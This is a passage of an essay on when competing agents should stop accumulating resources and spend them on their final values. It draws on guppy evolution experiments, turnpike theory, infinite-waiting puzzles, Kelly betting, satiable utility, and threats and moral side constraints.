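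Even a plant that can adjust needs a cue for how much of the season is left. Many plants flower once they have received a certain total amount of warmth. Johansson and Bolmgren show that this rule gives the best flowering date only if every season brings the same total. In an unusually warm year, the plant reaches its usual total early and flowers too soon instead of using the extra warmth to grow.

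### Guppies with and without predators

The biologists David Reznick and John Endler used guppies in the mountain streams of Trinidad to test how danger affects when animals begin to reproduce. Below the waterfalls, guppies live with pike cichlids and other fish that eat them, but the falls keep most predators out of the upper reaches. In two places, the biologists moved guppies from below a waterfall to a stretch above it that had no guppies, only a killifish that occasionally eats them.

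*Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) compared the descendants of these fish with guppies from below the falls. Wild guppies might mature late only because they are short of food, so the team kept fish from both places in the same laboratory conditions and measured their grandchildren. Any remaining difference was probably genetic.

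In the Aripo River, after 11 years (about 18 generations), male guppies from above the falls matured at 58 days instead of 49 and were 13% heavier. Females first gave birth at 94 days instead of 86 and put less of their food into reproduction early in life. In the El Cedro River, males matured 12 days later after only four years. Females had not changed measurably by then, but after seven and a half years they were larger and probably somewhat older when they first gave birth.

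The fish had evolved to wait longer before reproducing in a safer place, as expected, but the explanation was more complicated. When Reznick marked and recaptured wild guppies, he found that more of them died where there were predators, but the extra risk was about equal at every age. The theory he was using predicted no evolution in that case, for much the same reason that the cow does not change the plant's best date. A newborn guppy faces as much extra danger as its mother, so having young early does not protect them from predators. In an interview in Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, Reznick says he was upset at first, then realised that he had already seen the fish evolve. Something other than the direct risk of being eaten therefore had to be involved.

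Crowding probably caused the later maturity. Without predators, guppies multiply until food runs short, and in a crowded stream small young fish may do worse than large ones. If safety itself favoured later maturity, evolution should have started as soon as the fish arrived and then slowed down, whereas if crowding did, little should have changed until the stream filled up.

In *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019) describe moving between 38 and 64 pairs of guppies into each of four streams. They counted the fish every month and bred the stream fish's grandchildren in the laboratory every year. As the fish multiplied, the algae and insects they eat became scarcer, and young fish grew more slowly. Later maturity evolved in all four streams after a delay of two to three years, a long time for guppies, whose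 males usually live about five months (UC Riverside, 2019). The delay was a year longer in the two streams that started with fewer fish per square metre and took a year longer to fill.

Reznick and colleagues thought that crowding explained the delay better than the other causes they considered, such as a shortage of useful genetic variation at the start. The new populations grew quickly from the beginning, which would be surprising if the fish had been badly suited to a safe, empty stream. In artificial streams, guppies from places with predators also did much better than other guppies at low density, but lost this advantage at high density.

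For guppies, growing larger before breeding seems to have been an advantage because of competition for food, which safety made possible. According to *Sex-specific genetic differences in endurance swimming of Trinidadian guppies*, biologists have also tried moving guppies from safe streams to dangerous ones, but the transplants have never succeeded. This fits the idea that delaying reproduction works only in safe places, though the fish differ in too many ways to attribute the failures to late maturity alone.

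### From leaves and seeds to bakeries and libraries

The plant's problem resembles Tom's. He can reinvest his bakery's earnings, as the plant reinvests in leaves, and he is saving for the library. The plant's daily chance of death corresponds to Tom's hazard rate, the chance per year that he loses his savings. A fire might destroy the shop, or a rival or a government might seize it. Value drift belongs in the hazard rate too, because if Tom stopped caring about libraries, the library would get nothing from the shop, just as if the shop had burned down.

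Suppose the bakery returns 5% a year and the combined hazard is 2%. If Tom can spend only the bakery's income, then by the formula he should stop reinvesting when about 26 years remain, compared with 20 years if there were no danger. At a hazard of 5% or more, he should start on the library today. This limit on accumulate-then-spend applies even if Tom cares about readers a century from now exactly as much as about readers today, because saving for them is pointless if his savings disappear faster than they grow.

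As with seeds, only the difference in danger between the shop and the library matters. A library can also burn down, and future trustees can sell its books. If the library is in as much danger as the shop, that danger gives Tom no reason to hurry. Ines has more reason to hurry, because nobody can take away a voyage she has already made. Danger therefore gives the most reason to hurry when a value is safe once realised, such as a happy life that someone has already lived.

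Tom can sell the bakery and spend the proceeds, but an annual plant can't turn all its leaves into seeds on the last day of the season, so it has to switch from growing leaves to making seeds early. If Tom's savings are easy to sell and grow faster than the hazard erodes them, he should keep everything invested until the end and then spend it all. A salmon comes close to this when it uses up its own muscle to reach the spawning ground and fill its eggs. But Tom needs a buyer. A civilisation that had turned whole galaxies into factories would have nobody to sell them to, so it would have to start converting them some time before the end, as the plant does.

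For every plant that reaches the switch to reproduction, 599 die, but the type survives because other plants carry the same genes. If only one person wants the library, no one else will build it when her savings fail, so she might reasonably prefer a small library now to a tiny chance of an enormous one. An agent with many independent copies, or a cause with many independent supporters, is in a position more like the plant's.

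A more serious difference is that natural selection favors reproduction itself. A plant that stops growing to make seeds is still competing, because its seeds inherit the habit of growing first. But when Tom builds his library or the Eudaimonians make people happy, they spend resources on something that does not gather more, so this spending leaves no competitive descendants.

Two hypothetical types of poppy grow equally fast all summer and hold equal shares of the field until the last ten days, when one makes seeds and the other makes petals but no seeds. Up to this point, the example supports accumulate-then-spend, because growing first worked equally well for both purposes. But only the first type comes up the next spring. A third type that diverted 10% of its final effort from seeds to petals would fall to 35% of its starting abundance relative to the seed-only type after ten seasons,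 and to 0.5% after fifty.

The guppy experiments show that selection can change how long animals wait to reproduce within a few years. But every fish in them was waiting to reproduce, so the experiments don't show whether agents with other final goals could also save first and survive. Biology therefore gives good evidence that saving first can be a winning strategy when the return is high and savings are reasonably safe, but no evidence that it works for any final goal, because natural selection has kept only the savers that use their resources to produce more savers.

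Defenders of accumulate-then-spend can reply that their contest lasts only one season. In Shulman's race through space, the Locusts' descendants get no later chance to take over territory, provided that each side can hold what it has won. The poppy with the petals would then lose nothing by having no seeds. If there were several seasons, it could still keep up by making only seeds in every season before the last, but it would have to know which season was the last.

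## When accumulation should stop

Economists have studied how an economy should build up goods over a known, fixed number of years when it wants a particular mix of them at the end. In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that if the period is long enough, an efficient plan spends almost all of it close to the path on which the whole economy grows fastest, whatever the target mix. Economists call this path the turnpike, after the American word for a toll road. Drivers going a long way do best to take the fast road even if it doesn't lead straight to their destinations, and those going to different towns share it until they reach their exits.

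### Timber and steel

Suppose two towns each own 50 units of timber and 50 of steel. One wants to finish with 90% timber, for a fleet of ships, and the other with 90% steel, for a bridge. Each year a town uses up its whole stock in production and gets back

2.2 × √(timber × steel)

units of new stock, which it can divide between timber and steel as it likes. With 50 of each it gets 110 units, so it grows by 10%. With 60 and 40 it gets about 108, and with 90 and 10 it gets only 66.

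Both towns should therefore keep equal amounts of timber and steel until the last year, and only then produce the mix they want. After thirty years each has 1,745 units. For the first 29 years, nobody could tell the shipbuilders from the bridge-builders by looking at what they own, as accumulate-then-spend requires. A town that wanted 60% timber and kept to that mix from the first year would finish with only 965 units.

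In most economies, changing the mix takes longer than a year. Roy Radner's 1961 proof shows why the result still holds. In the example, the economy loses at least 2% compared with the turnpike for each year its mix is as uneven as 60 to 40. If getting onto the turnpike and off again would lose 30% of the final stock, staying off it for 18 years would lose more. An efficient plan therefore stays off for at most 17 years, whether the period lasts thirty years or three thousand. Lionel McKenzie and others extended the theorem to economies with many goods.

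The theorem assumes that an economy can convert its goods late. If the ships need timber from 200-year-old oaks, the shipbuilders have to plant the oaks two centuries before the end, and they will fall behind the bridge-builders if the oaks produce nothing in the meantime. The basic model, which goes back to John von Neumann, also treats workers' consumption as an input, like fuel. People eat because it enables them to work, and nobody enjoys anything for its own sake until the final date. This resembles Bostrom's scenario of minds that do nothing but work, except that in this model the work eventually stops.

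Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, examined how much of the theorem still holds if technology also changes along the way. Under certain conditions, the prices associated with different efficient plans still converge, so planners with different targets would come to agree on how much steel a unit of timber is worth.

The theorem is much less useful without a final date. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes a similar pattern in models where people also consume along the way. The further off the final date, the more closely the best plan resembles the plan for an economy that never ends. If nobody consumes along the way in an economy that never ends, there is no reason to leave the turnpike, so nobody ever builds the ships or the bridge.

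### The wine that keeps improving

The philosopher John Pollock published a puzzle about when to stop waiting in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. Whatever day its owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better. If she therefore waits every day, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

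Tom's bakery raises the same problem if he, or a trust that carries out his wishes, can wait indefinitely. If the return on savings is r, the hazard rate is h, and he spends everything after T years, the expected size of his library is multiplied by

e^((r − h)T)

The average size of the library grows without limit as he waits, whenever r is above h. He can't use the plant's switching formula to choose a date, because it counts back from the end of the season and he has no fixed end. With a return of 5% and a hazard of 2%, waiting a century makes the library 20 times as large on average, but he has only a 14% chance of still having anything to build it with. Waiting five centuries makes it over three million times as large on average, but the chance of any library is about one in 22,000. If he never stops waiting, he is certain to lose the shop eventually.

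*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which the waiting itself is unpleasant. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. He gets the same offer every evening and always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

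One remedy is to commit to a date for stopping. Arntzenius and colleagues explain how commitment helps with another puzzle, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may keep any finite number, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the others. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she keeps them and stays in the Garden. If she is free to revise her plan, she has just as good a reason to take another piece after the millionth.

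They conclude that if Eve can't bind herself and her choices don't influence her later ones, it is rational for her to take every piece, even though this ruins her. On their view, she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she reasons badly. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the principle behind this defence, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves.

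Eve's commitment would have to be almost perfect. If she had even one chance in ten million of giving in at each later piece, and the chances were independent, she would take infinitely many. Tom is in a better position because he has to spend only once. If he had a one in a thousand chance each year of building the library on impulse, he would certainly build it eventually, unless he lost the shop first.

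Waiting indefinitely also lets rivals exploit an agent. Suppose Tom has put the bakery in a trust that must build the library this year, and a lawyer offers to postpone the date by a year for a small fee. Another year's growth is worth more than the fee, so Tom pays, and he pays again every year after that. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, agents in cases like Eve's can be exploited this way even though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. Tom could lose his money even though his preferences are consistent, unlike those of Omohundro's driver.

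An agent could look for a plan that is good enough rather than the best one. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that agents in a complicated world can't choose a plan by checking that no better one exists, because one almost always does. For example, an office robot may do better to deliver a document to the first office than to the second. Delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better than either, but delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still. If rationality required a plan that nothing could improve on, the robot would never be able to choose one and act.

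Tom might decide that 50,000 books are enough. This works well if more books would add little. Arntzenius and colleagues say that an agent whose satisfaction has a ceiling can get very close to it by choosing a large number. If every extra book matters as much as the last, any threshold is arbitrary, and Tom will have the same reason to wait another year when he reaches it.

He can also accept that no best date exists and rank the choices instead, as Arntzenius and colleagues suggest. In Tom's case, a later date ranks above an earlier one, and any date ranks above never. This seems to describe the problem correctly, but it doesn't help him choose between 2100 and 2200. Committing to a date is more useful in practice because it at least guarantees that he spends something if his savings last.

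### What could bring the contest to an end

A commitment determines when Tom will spend, but it doesn't make spending safe. If the other bakers are still expanding when he sells his ovens to buy books, he loses his business to them. That danger has to end and his reason to wait has to weaken, but the same event might not cause both.

The resources within reach could run out. Tom's street might have no more customers to win, or a civilisation might settle the last galaxy it can reach. An agent would notice this when its expeditions kept finding that someone else had arrived first, though news from a billion light years away takes at least a billion years to reach it. An agent that stops too early leaves the remaining places to its rivals, while one that continues too long wastes whatever it put into the expeditions that found nothing.

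Regions far behind the front may also remain useful to the race for a long time. In the original post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman imagines racers dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, and using them to advise the colonists at the front how to travel a trillionth faster for a while. Once all territory is claimed, racers no longer have a reason to explore, but they still have a reason to take territory from their neighbours.

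Growth probably has to fall to zero eventually, since 2% a year for ten thousand years would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Unless output can grow almost without using more matter, this limits how long the contest can continue at anything like present rates. But the limit is loose, because ten thousand years is long enough for even a tiny yearly handicap to leave a group with almost nothing.

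An agent can tell when to stop saving by measuring its own return. If it is perfectly patient and can spend its savings quickly, it should stop when the return falls to the hazard rate. Suppose a family trust's return starts at 5% a year and falls steadily to zero over 500 years, while the hazard stays at 1% a year. The best time to spend is year 400. Spending 50 years too early or too late loses 12% of the expected value, and 100 years loses 39%. Small errors matter little because growth and hazard nearly cancel out around the best date.

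Mistaking a pause in growth for its end is a more serious error. Economies grew very slowly for most of recorded history, and a family that assumed in 1700 that this was permanent might have spent its fortune just before the industrial revolution.

Slower growth can also remove the puzzle about waiting. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans modelled an economy in which extra capital adds less and less to output. He found that a best plan exists even for a planner who weighs the future and the present equally, provided the planner adds up the average satisfaction at each date. Such a planner builds up capital until it supports the highest lasting standard of living, after which more saving would achieve nothing.

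The result changes if the planner counts every person and the population grows forever. The longer the planner then puts off a splurge, the more people it can benefit, and no best plan exists unless the planner discounts the future. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

Secure property could make spending safe even while growth continues. A shopkeeper can close his shop for a month without losing the building, because courts and police protect his title. To judge whether its property is secure, an agent could look at how often others try to seize property, how often they succeed, and how much owners have to pay for protection. Peace alone is weak evidence, since attackers may be waiting for owners to lower their guard. An agent can lose everything if it relaxes too early, but waiting longer than necessary uses up years in which it could have used what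 it owned.

Security gives a patient saver more reason to wait. If Tom's annual risk of losing his savings falls from 2% to zero, the expected size of his library grows by 5% for each year of delay instead of 3%. He no longer needs to keep up with rivals, but he may go on saving because waiting still leads to a larger library.

The survivors could also agree to keep what they each have and stop building weapons. Each would want proof that the others were complying, and the best proof is that they have spent their resources in ways they can't reverse. A rival that has melted down its cannons to cast church bells can't quickly rearm. Whoever disarms first might lose everything to a rival that cheats, but if everyone waits for the others to go first, they all keep spending on weapons.

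Disarming in small steps reduces the danger from a rival's cheating. If two rivals start with 100 warships each, scrap five each per round, and inspect each other after every round, one that cheats in the first round leads by only 100 to 95. This helps only if that lead isn't enough to win a war. A rival that values only expansion would have no reason to sign such an agreement.

### Spending a little at a time

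None of these events would make an agent completely safe. Someone could always invent a new weapon or break a treaty, so an agent that spends only when nobody can threaten it may never spend, even though each delay could look reasonable. Suppose that waiting another century loses 1% of everything the agent could still enjoy, while relaxing now carries a 2% chance of losing it all. The agent should wait, and if the danger never falls, it will reach the same conclusion every century.

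Defenders can reply that the agent can spend part of its income and save the rest. Suppose it spends half its income on what it values while its rivals reinvest all of theirs. If everyone earns 5% a year, its wealth relative to theirs halves every 28 years, but if everyone earns 0.01%, halving takes about 14,000 years. As growth slows, the agent can therefore spend a larger part of its income without falling behind quickly.

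For example, suppose returns start at 5% and halve every century. The table shows what happens to agents that start spending half their income at different dates and continue forever.

| When spending starts | Final wealth, compared with an equal rival that never spends |
|---|---|
| Now | 3% |
| After 500 years | 89% |
| After 1,000 years | 99.6% |

The agent doesn't need to know exactly when to stop accumulating. It can start by spending a small fraction of its income on its final values and raise that fraction as its return on investment falls. It also has less reason to wait as time passes. After 500 years, reinvesting everything from then on would increase its resources by only another 25%, so any later stopping date is nearly as good as another.

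This answers the worry about rivals that grow faster, but the agent must also be able to defend what it has. The amount of resources this requires is as uncertain here as it was in the race through space, but defence can be partial.

Suppose one unit of resources spent on defence can stop three spent on attack. If an agent's only rival has the same income and spends all of it on weapons, the agent must spend a third of its own income on defence and can spend the rest on what it values for as long as the rivalry lasts. If two such rivals join forces, it must spend two thirds on defence. If one unit of defence stops only one unit of attack, a single such rival forces it to spend its whole income on defence.

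## Values that a limited amount can satisfy

The premise of common means is that more resources serve almost any final value, but it doesn't include how much more. Once Ines owns a seaworthy boat and has stocked it for the voyage, a second boat doesn't help her. Tom could keep buying books as long as he had money, though the millionth might matter less to him than the first. Agents that want different amounts may differ in their reasons to keep competing, the risks they take, and the bargains they strike.

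### How value grows with resources

Economists describe these differences with a utility function, which gives the utility u that an agent gets from an amount of resources x. If the function is bounded, u never passes a certain ceiling, so the value is satiable. If it is linear, u rises by the same amount with every extra unit of x, so the value is insatiable. A logarithmic function also has no ceiling, but x must double each time for u to rise by the same amount.

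The difference is largest when there is a lot to win. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate that self-copying probes could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with one star, gains 10²⁰, and then loses half of them.

| Utility | Formula | Value lost with half the stars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | u = x | 50% |
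| Logarithmic | u = ln x | 1.5% |
| Bounded | u = x/(x + 1) | one part in 10²⁰ |

It isn't always obvious whether a limited amount of resources would satisfy an agent's values. A comfortable life for everyone now living seems to need only a limited amount. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, 5% of world output would give every person $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare, once the economy had grown to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. Even a whole star for each of eight billion people would take less than one part in a hundred million of the stars within reach. But if people could live for as long as they liked, their wants might keep growing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Others want more than their neighbours have, which no amount of resources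 could give everyone.

Wanting as many happy lives as possible is the standard example of an insatiable value. The supply of stars limits how many lives there can be, but the agent would still gain from more. An agent who would be content with 10³⁵ lives is harder to classify. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support roughly that many biological human lives, or 10⁵⁸ or more digital minds. The agent would need nearly all of those stars if only biological lives counted, but only about one part in 10²³ of them if digital lives counted too.

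An agent that wants only safety may compete as hard as a pure expander, even though nobody can be more than 100% safe. To have a 99% chance of lasting a century, it has to cut its yearly risk of destruction to about one in 10,000. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it has to cut that risk to about one in 100 million. If doubling its defences halves the risk, the longer period takes 10,000 times as much defence, even if its enemies don't arm themselves any further. If they double their weapons, the agent has to double its defences to keep its risk the same. Safety therefore tends to require a share of all resources rather than a fixed amount.

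### When an agent has enough

An agent that has enough to satisfy its values has no reason to accumulate more. If it stops while total resources grow by 5% a year, its share of them halves about every 14 years and falls from 10% to a millionth in under 250 years. Selection therefore works against satiable values, much as it worked against the easily satisfied investors in the market models.

Few people want only one thing, though. Suppose Ines cares about her own comfort, with logarithmic utility, and also cares a little about relieving poverty, with linear utility. If she spends x on herself and y on the poor, her total utility might be

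a ln x + y

When she has spent x pounds on herself, another pound spent on herself is worth a/x to her, and a pound given to the poor is worth 1. So she spends the first a pounds on herself and gives away the rest. If a is £10 million, she gives nothing when she has £5 million, but she gives 99% when she has £1 billion. Getting rich has made her insatiable in practice, so she has a reason to keep accumulating money after her own needs are met.

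MacAskill and Moorhouse accept a general version of this argument. If people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to the preferences that level off most slowly. They are less sure that these preferences will be generous, since someone might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to himself. Billionaires today hold about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence that wealth alone does not make people generous, and it is weaker still because some of them may be saving to give later (accumulate-then-spend).

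### Staking everything

Selection can also work against insatiable values, because they encourage an agent to take larger risks. Suppose a gambler can bet any part of her money, at even odds, on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Every pound she stakes on heads gains 20p on average. If her utility is linear in money, she wants the highest average, so she stakes everything in every round. After 20 rounds she has, on average, 38 times what she started with, but this average combines a 0.004% chance of about a million times her starting money with a 99.996% chance of nothing.

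Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how a gambler could grow rich more reliably. His gambler receives baseball results over an unreliable private wire, in time to bet on them, and stakes the same fraction f of his money each time. If he wins with probability p, his long-run growth rate per round is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

A larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. Growth is fastest when f = 2p − 1. For this coin, that means staking 20%, which gives growth of about 2% a round. In a typical run of 20 rounds, with 12 wins and 8 losses, the gambler's money grows by half. Kelly showed that in a game that never ends, this gambler will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

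*Optimal Gambling Systems* describes a critical fraction of a gambler's fortune. If she stakes more than this on each bet, her fortune shrinks towards zero, even though every bet is favourable and she never stakes everything. For this coin, the critical fraction is about 39%.

So insatiable values are not always fitter. A linear agent keeps accumulating resources after a satiable one has stopped, but if accumulating means taking bets like these, it will almost certainly lose everything before this gives it an advantage.

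The result is different for a large group. Suppose a million linear agents and a million Kelly bettors each start with one pound and toss separate coins. After 20 rounds only about 37 of the linear agents have any money, but those 37 hold about 95% of the total. After 50 rounds the chance that even one linear agent still has money is less than one in 100,000, so the Kelly bettors almost certainly hold everything. Which value does better therefore depends on when the betting stops. If all the linear agents bet on the same coin, a single loss bankrupts the whole group, just as an August frost kills every plant of a type that always flowers in September.

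### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, agreed that over many rounds the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer, but denied that this makes Kelly's stake right for everyone. Over any finite number of rounds, an agent whose utility isn't logarithmic may do better by its own standards with a different strategy. If the linear agent switched to Kelly's stake for 20 rounds, its average result would drop from 38 times its starting money to 2.2 times. Kelly had conceded much of this, writing that in a game of fixed length the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

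In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), the finance professor William Ziemba defends Kelly betting in practice but grants that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He describes a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each made 700 bets with an average gain of 14% per pound staked. With Kelly's stakes, 166 gamblers ended with more than a hundred times their starting money, but 130 failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest lost 98%.

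Samuelson's objection is a problem for accumulate-then-spend because the linear agent may understand Kelly's strategy perfectly, be able to carry it out, and still prefer the bet that will probably ruin it. That preference comes from what the agent values, so it isn't a mistake the agent could fix by copying the Kelly bettor, as Tom copies Ines's opening hours. Two equally able agents that both want more resources can therefore grow at different rates because their final values differ.

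### Reasons for an insatiable agent to be careful

A limit on winnings changes the linear agent's best strategy. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated version of the 60% coin, with payouts capped at $250 per person. In their simulations, players who staked between 10% and 20% of their money each time reached the limit about 95% of the time. A player who always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the limit, gets there only about 19% of the time. With time for about 300 tosses, the cautious player wins far more on average, so even someone who values every dollar equally has good reason to bet cautiously if she knows about the limit.

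The reachable universe sets a limit of this kind. A linear agent can't win more than all of it, so with enough time it should take small, favourable bets. But if a rival could claim everything within ten rounds, slow growth is no use and the agent has to gamble. The limit also has little effect early on if the agent starts with a tiny share. An agent that owns one star out of 10²⁰ could double its holdings 66 times before reaching the limit, so in the early rounds it has almost the same reason to stake everything as if there were no limit.

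Only 21% of the people in the experiment reached the limit, 28% went broke, and 18 of the 61 staked everything on a single toss at some point. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that staking everything can be rational for someone with other money outside the game, which these people presumably had. But outside money can't explain why 41 of them bet on tails at least once. Most were finance students or young professionals, and only five had heard of Kelly's rule, so their losses probably came more from poor strategy than from insatiable values.

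Satiable agents have reasons to gamble too. According to Samuelson, an agent whose utility has an upper limit should usually take more risk than it would under Kelly's rule while it is poor, and less once it is rich. If Ines is 59 and has a tenth of the price of the boat she wants, a bet at long odds may be her only chance of sailing. Once she can afford the boat, she should stop betting.

Agents can also share their risks. Suppose 100 agents each stake everything on a separate toss and divide the winnings equally. About 60 win each time, so the group's money typically grows by nearly 20% a round, about ten times as fast as a lone Kelly bettor's. The chance that all 100 lose at once is negligible. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, argue that cooperation may have evolved because sharing raises long-run growth. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric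 Brownian motion* (2019) describes a similar model in which each member's long-run growth approaches the average as more individuals join.

In a large enough pool, cautious agents can stake everything too, so attitudes to risk make little difference to how fast anyone grows. The linear agent has the least reason to join, because its average result is the same inside the pool as outside. Even a small membership fee would keep it out, unless it worried about a limit on its winnings. Pooling can spread the losses from separate shipwrecks, but it fails when everyone faces the same risk, such as a war that destroys all the agents.

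Spreading one's holdings doesn't guarantee a leading position either. Bostrom and colleagues note that even a perfectly diversified actor could lose its place at the top to "some upstart who scores a jackpot". Some agents will always be willing to gamble, and if there are enough of them, one may win. An agent that only wants to be safe therefore has to worry about other agents' winning bets as well as its own losses.

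### What a millionth can buy

A satiable value can do well even while selection works against it. Suppose its supporters start with 10% of all resources and need only a millionth of the total. They could lose 99.999% of their share and still get everything they wanted.

Bostrom and colleagues call such values "resource-satiable". They expect that very advanced AI could make the economy so large that a tiny fraction of it would almost fully satisfy many of these values. A rich enough state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1% of its output, and whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything at all. Similarly, a planner might care a great deal about people's wish to eat meat and only slightly about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the economy is large enough,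 even a slight concern for animals is enough for the planner to discourage it.

They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It can arise when many actors with different values each keep some influence, or when one extremely powerful actor is at least slightly generous. It covers only values that have a little support and that nobody strongly opposes for reasons other than the resources they use. If a powerful group hates Tom's library, he can't count on getting it just because it needs few resources.

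Trade can achieve the same result without generosity. In an example from Forethought, most people want a fairly familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each group gets nearly everything it wants, because the majority has no use for the stars it gives up.

The two groups could also trade risks. If nobody knows whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, a group with a satiable value would rather have a small region for certain, while a linear group cares only about the average amount it would get and can gamble on the galaxy. Some groups also care about having resources soon, and others about having them near home.

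Trade achieves less between two values that no amount can satisfy. If one group wants as much bliss as possible and another wants as much wisdom as possible, any star that one group uses is unavailable to the other. They may still find what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, such as a society of beings that are both blissful and wise. But if the most efficient way to produce each value produces none of the other, a mixture may be little better for either group than keeping its own half of the stars. Having similar values doesn't necessarily make trade more useful. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares about the environment.

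The timing of the bargain also matters. While Ines has less than £10 million, she wants money mainly for her own comfort, so a deal that secures that comfort gives her most of what she wants. Once she has £1 billion, she values each further pound as much as the last and is much harder to satisfy. Forethought argues that, in negotiations over the future generally, people may be easier to reach agreement with before they become very rich.

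### How threats undo a good bargain

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, she spends his resources on things he doesn't value. Either way, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas trade was supposed to leave both sides better off.

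A value that takes few resources to satisfy may also be easy to attack. Someone who wants nobody to suffer might need very few resources to look after everyone, but a rival might need equally few to create new suffering. An enormous surplus may not make up for this. Suppose 99% of resources produce good things and 1% go into carrying out threats. If a view subtracts the bad from the good and then applies a ceiling, the result may still be far above the ceiling before it is applied, so the threats make no difference. If the view applies the ceiling to the good alone and then subtracts the bad, more good things can't compensate for the suffering once the good has reached its ceiling. If the bad has a limit of the same size and also reaches it, the total is zero.

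MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied threats in depth. They say little has been published on the subject, partly because spreading the idea may encourage people to make threats. They suggest that preventing threats may be worth a great deal of effort. They hope that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, but doubt that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

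Without such a system, the supporters of a satiable value can't safely trade away almost everything they own. A millionth of all resources might be plenty for the life they want, but not enough to stop a neighbour with the rest from taking it. Like the agent that wants only safety, they then need a larger share to protect the small one they use. This problem differs from the power of small groups to threaten large ones, because here the large group can break its promise.

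### Share and success

Whether a value survives competition therefore depends on whether one measures the share of resources its supporters hold or how far they get what they want. Either can be high while the other is low. With an enforceable agreement, the people who want the Milky Way can lose nearly all their share of resources and still get everything they want. Ruth could keep her whole share of the bread trade and never play the piano, if stopping work at any point would lose her the shop.

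Shulman counted an even split with the Locusts as half as good as having the whole universe. That is right for an agent that wants as many happy lives as possible, because half the stars support half the lives. But for an agent that only wants the people now alive to have good lives, half the stars are almost as good as all of them.

The strict claim that selection does not change anyone's share fails for satiable values, because their supporters have a reason to stop accumulating. But the original fear was that the things people care about would disappear, and a satiable value can survive a very large loss of share if what remains is enough and is secure. The same loss is much worse for an insatiable value with linear utility, because supporters who end up with a millionth of the resources they might have had get only a millionth of the value.

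## Values that cannot be put off

A small share of the world's resources is enough to satisfy some values, but only if it arrives in time. Tom can wait, because his library can open in any decade. But some people would rather lose the contest than lie to win it. Others want to run their own lives while it lasts, look after people who will die before it ends, or avoid making anyone suffer by competing. Even someone who cared about the year 3000 as much as this year could hold all of these values, and would still have to act on them now, despite the disadvantage in the contest.

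### Rules about what one may do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick made respect for individual rights the key standard for judging what a state does. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated rights as side constraints. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can save several innocent people only by killing one innocent person. If the sheriff's goal were to minimize innocent deaths, he should kill that person. On Nozick's view he may not, because the person's rights limit what he may do, even when violating them would save more lives.

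An introduction to Nozick by Essential Scholars (2022) explains that side constraints protect people's capacity to form a plan for their lives and act on it. Using someone as a means to other people's ends disregards that capacity.

Suppose Tom could ruin Ines by falsely telling customers that she has rats in her kitchen. Victor, a new baker on the street, would say it about either of them, but Tom won't. Tom can't put off being honest until he has won, because if he tells the lie this year, he will still have told it however honest he is afterwards. He could partly make up for it by repaying Ines for her lost trade after he wins, but he would still have deceived his customers.

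Substitution is more promising, since Tom might win the same customers with better bread. A side constraint puts him at a disadvantage equal to the gap between the best strategy available and the best one he allows himself. That gap may be zero for years, then large on a day when a lie would decide the contest. Carlsmith lists such constraints among the ways good values could lose to others, and notes that in fiction the hero who refuses to cheat often wins anyway.

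### Living well in the meantime

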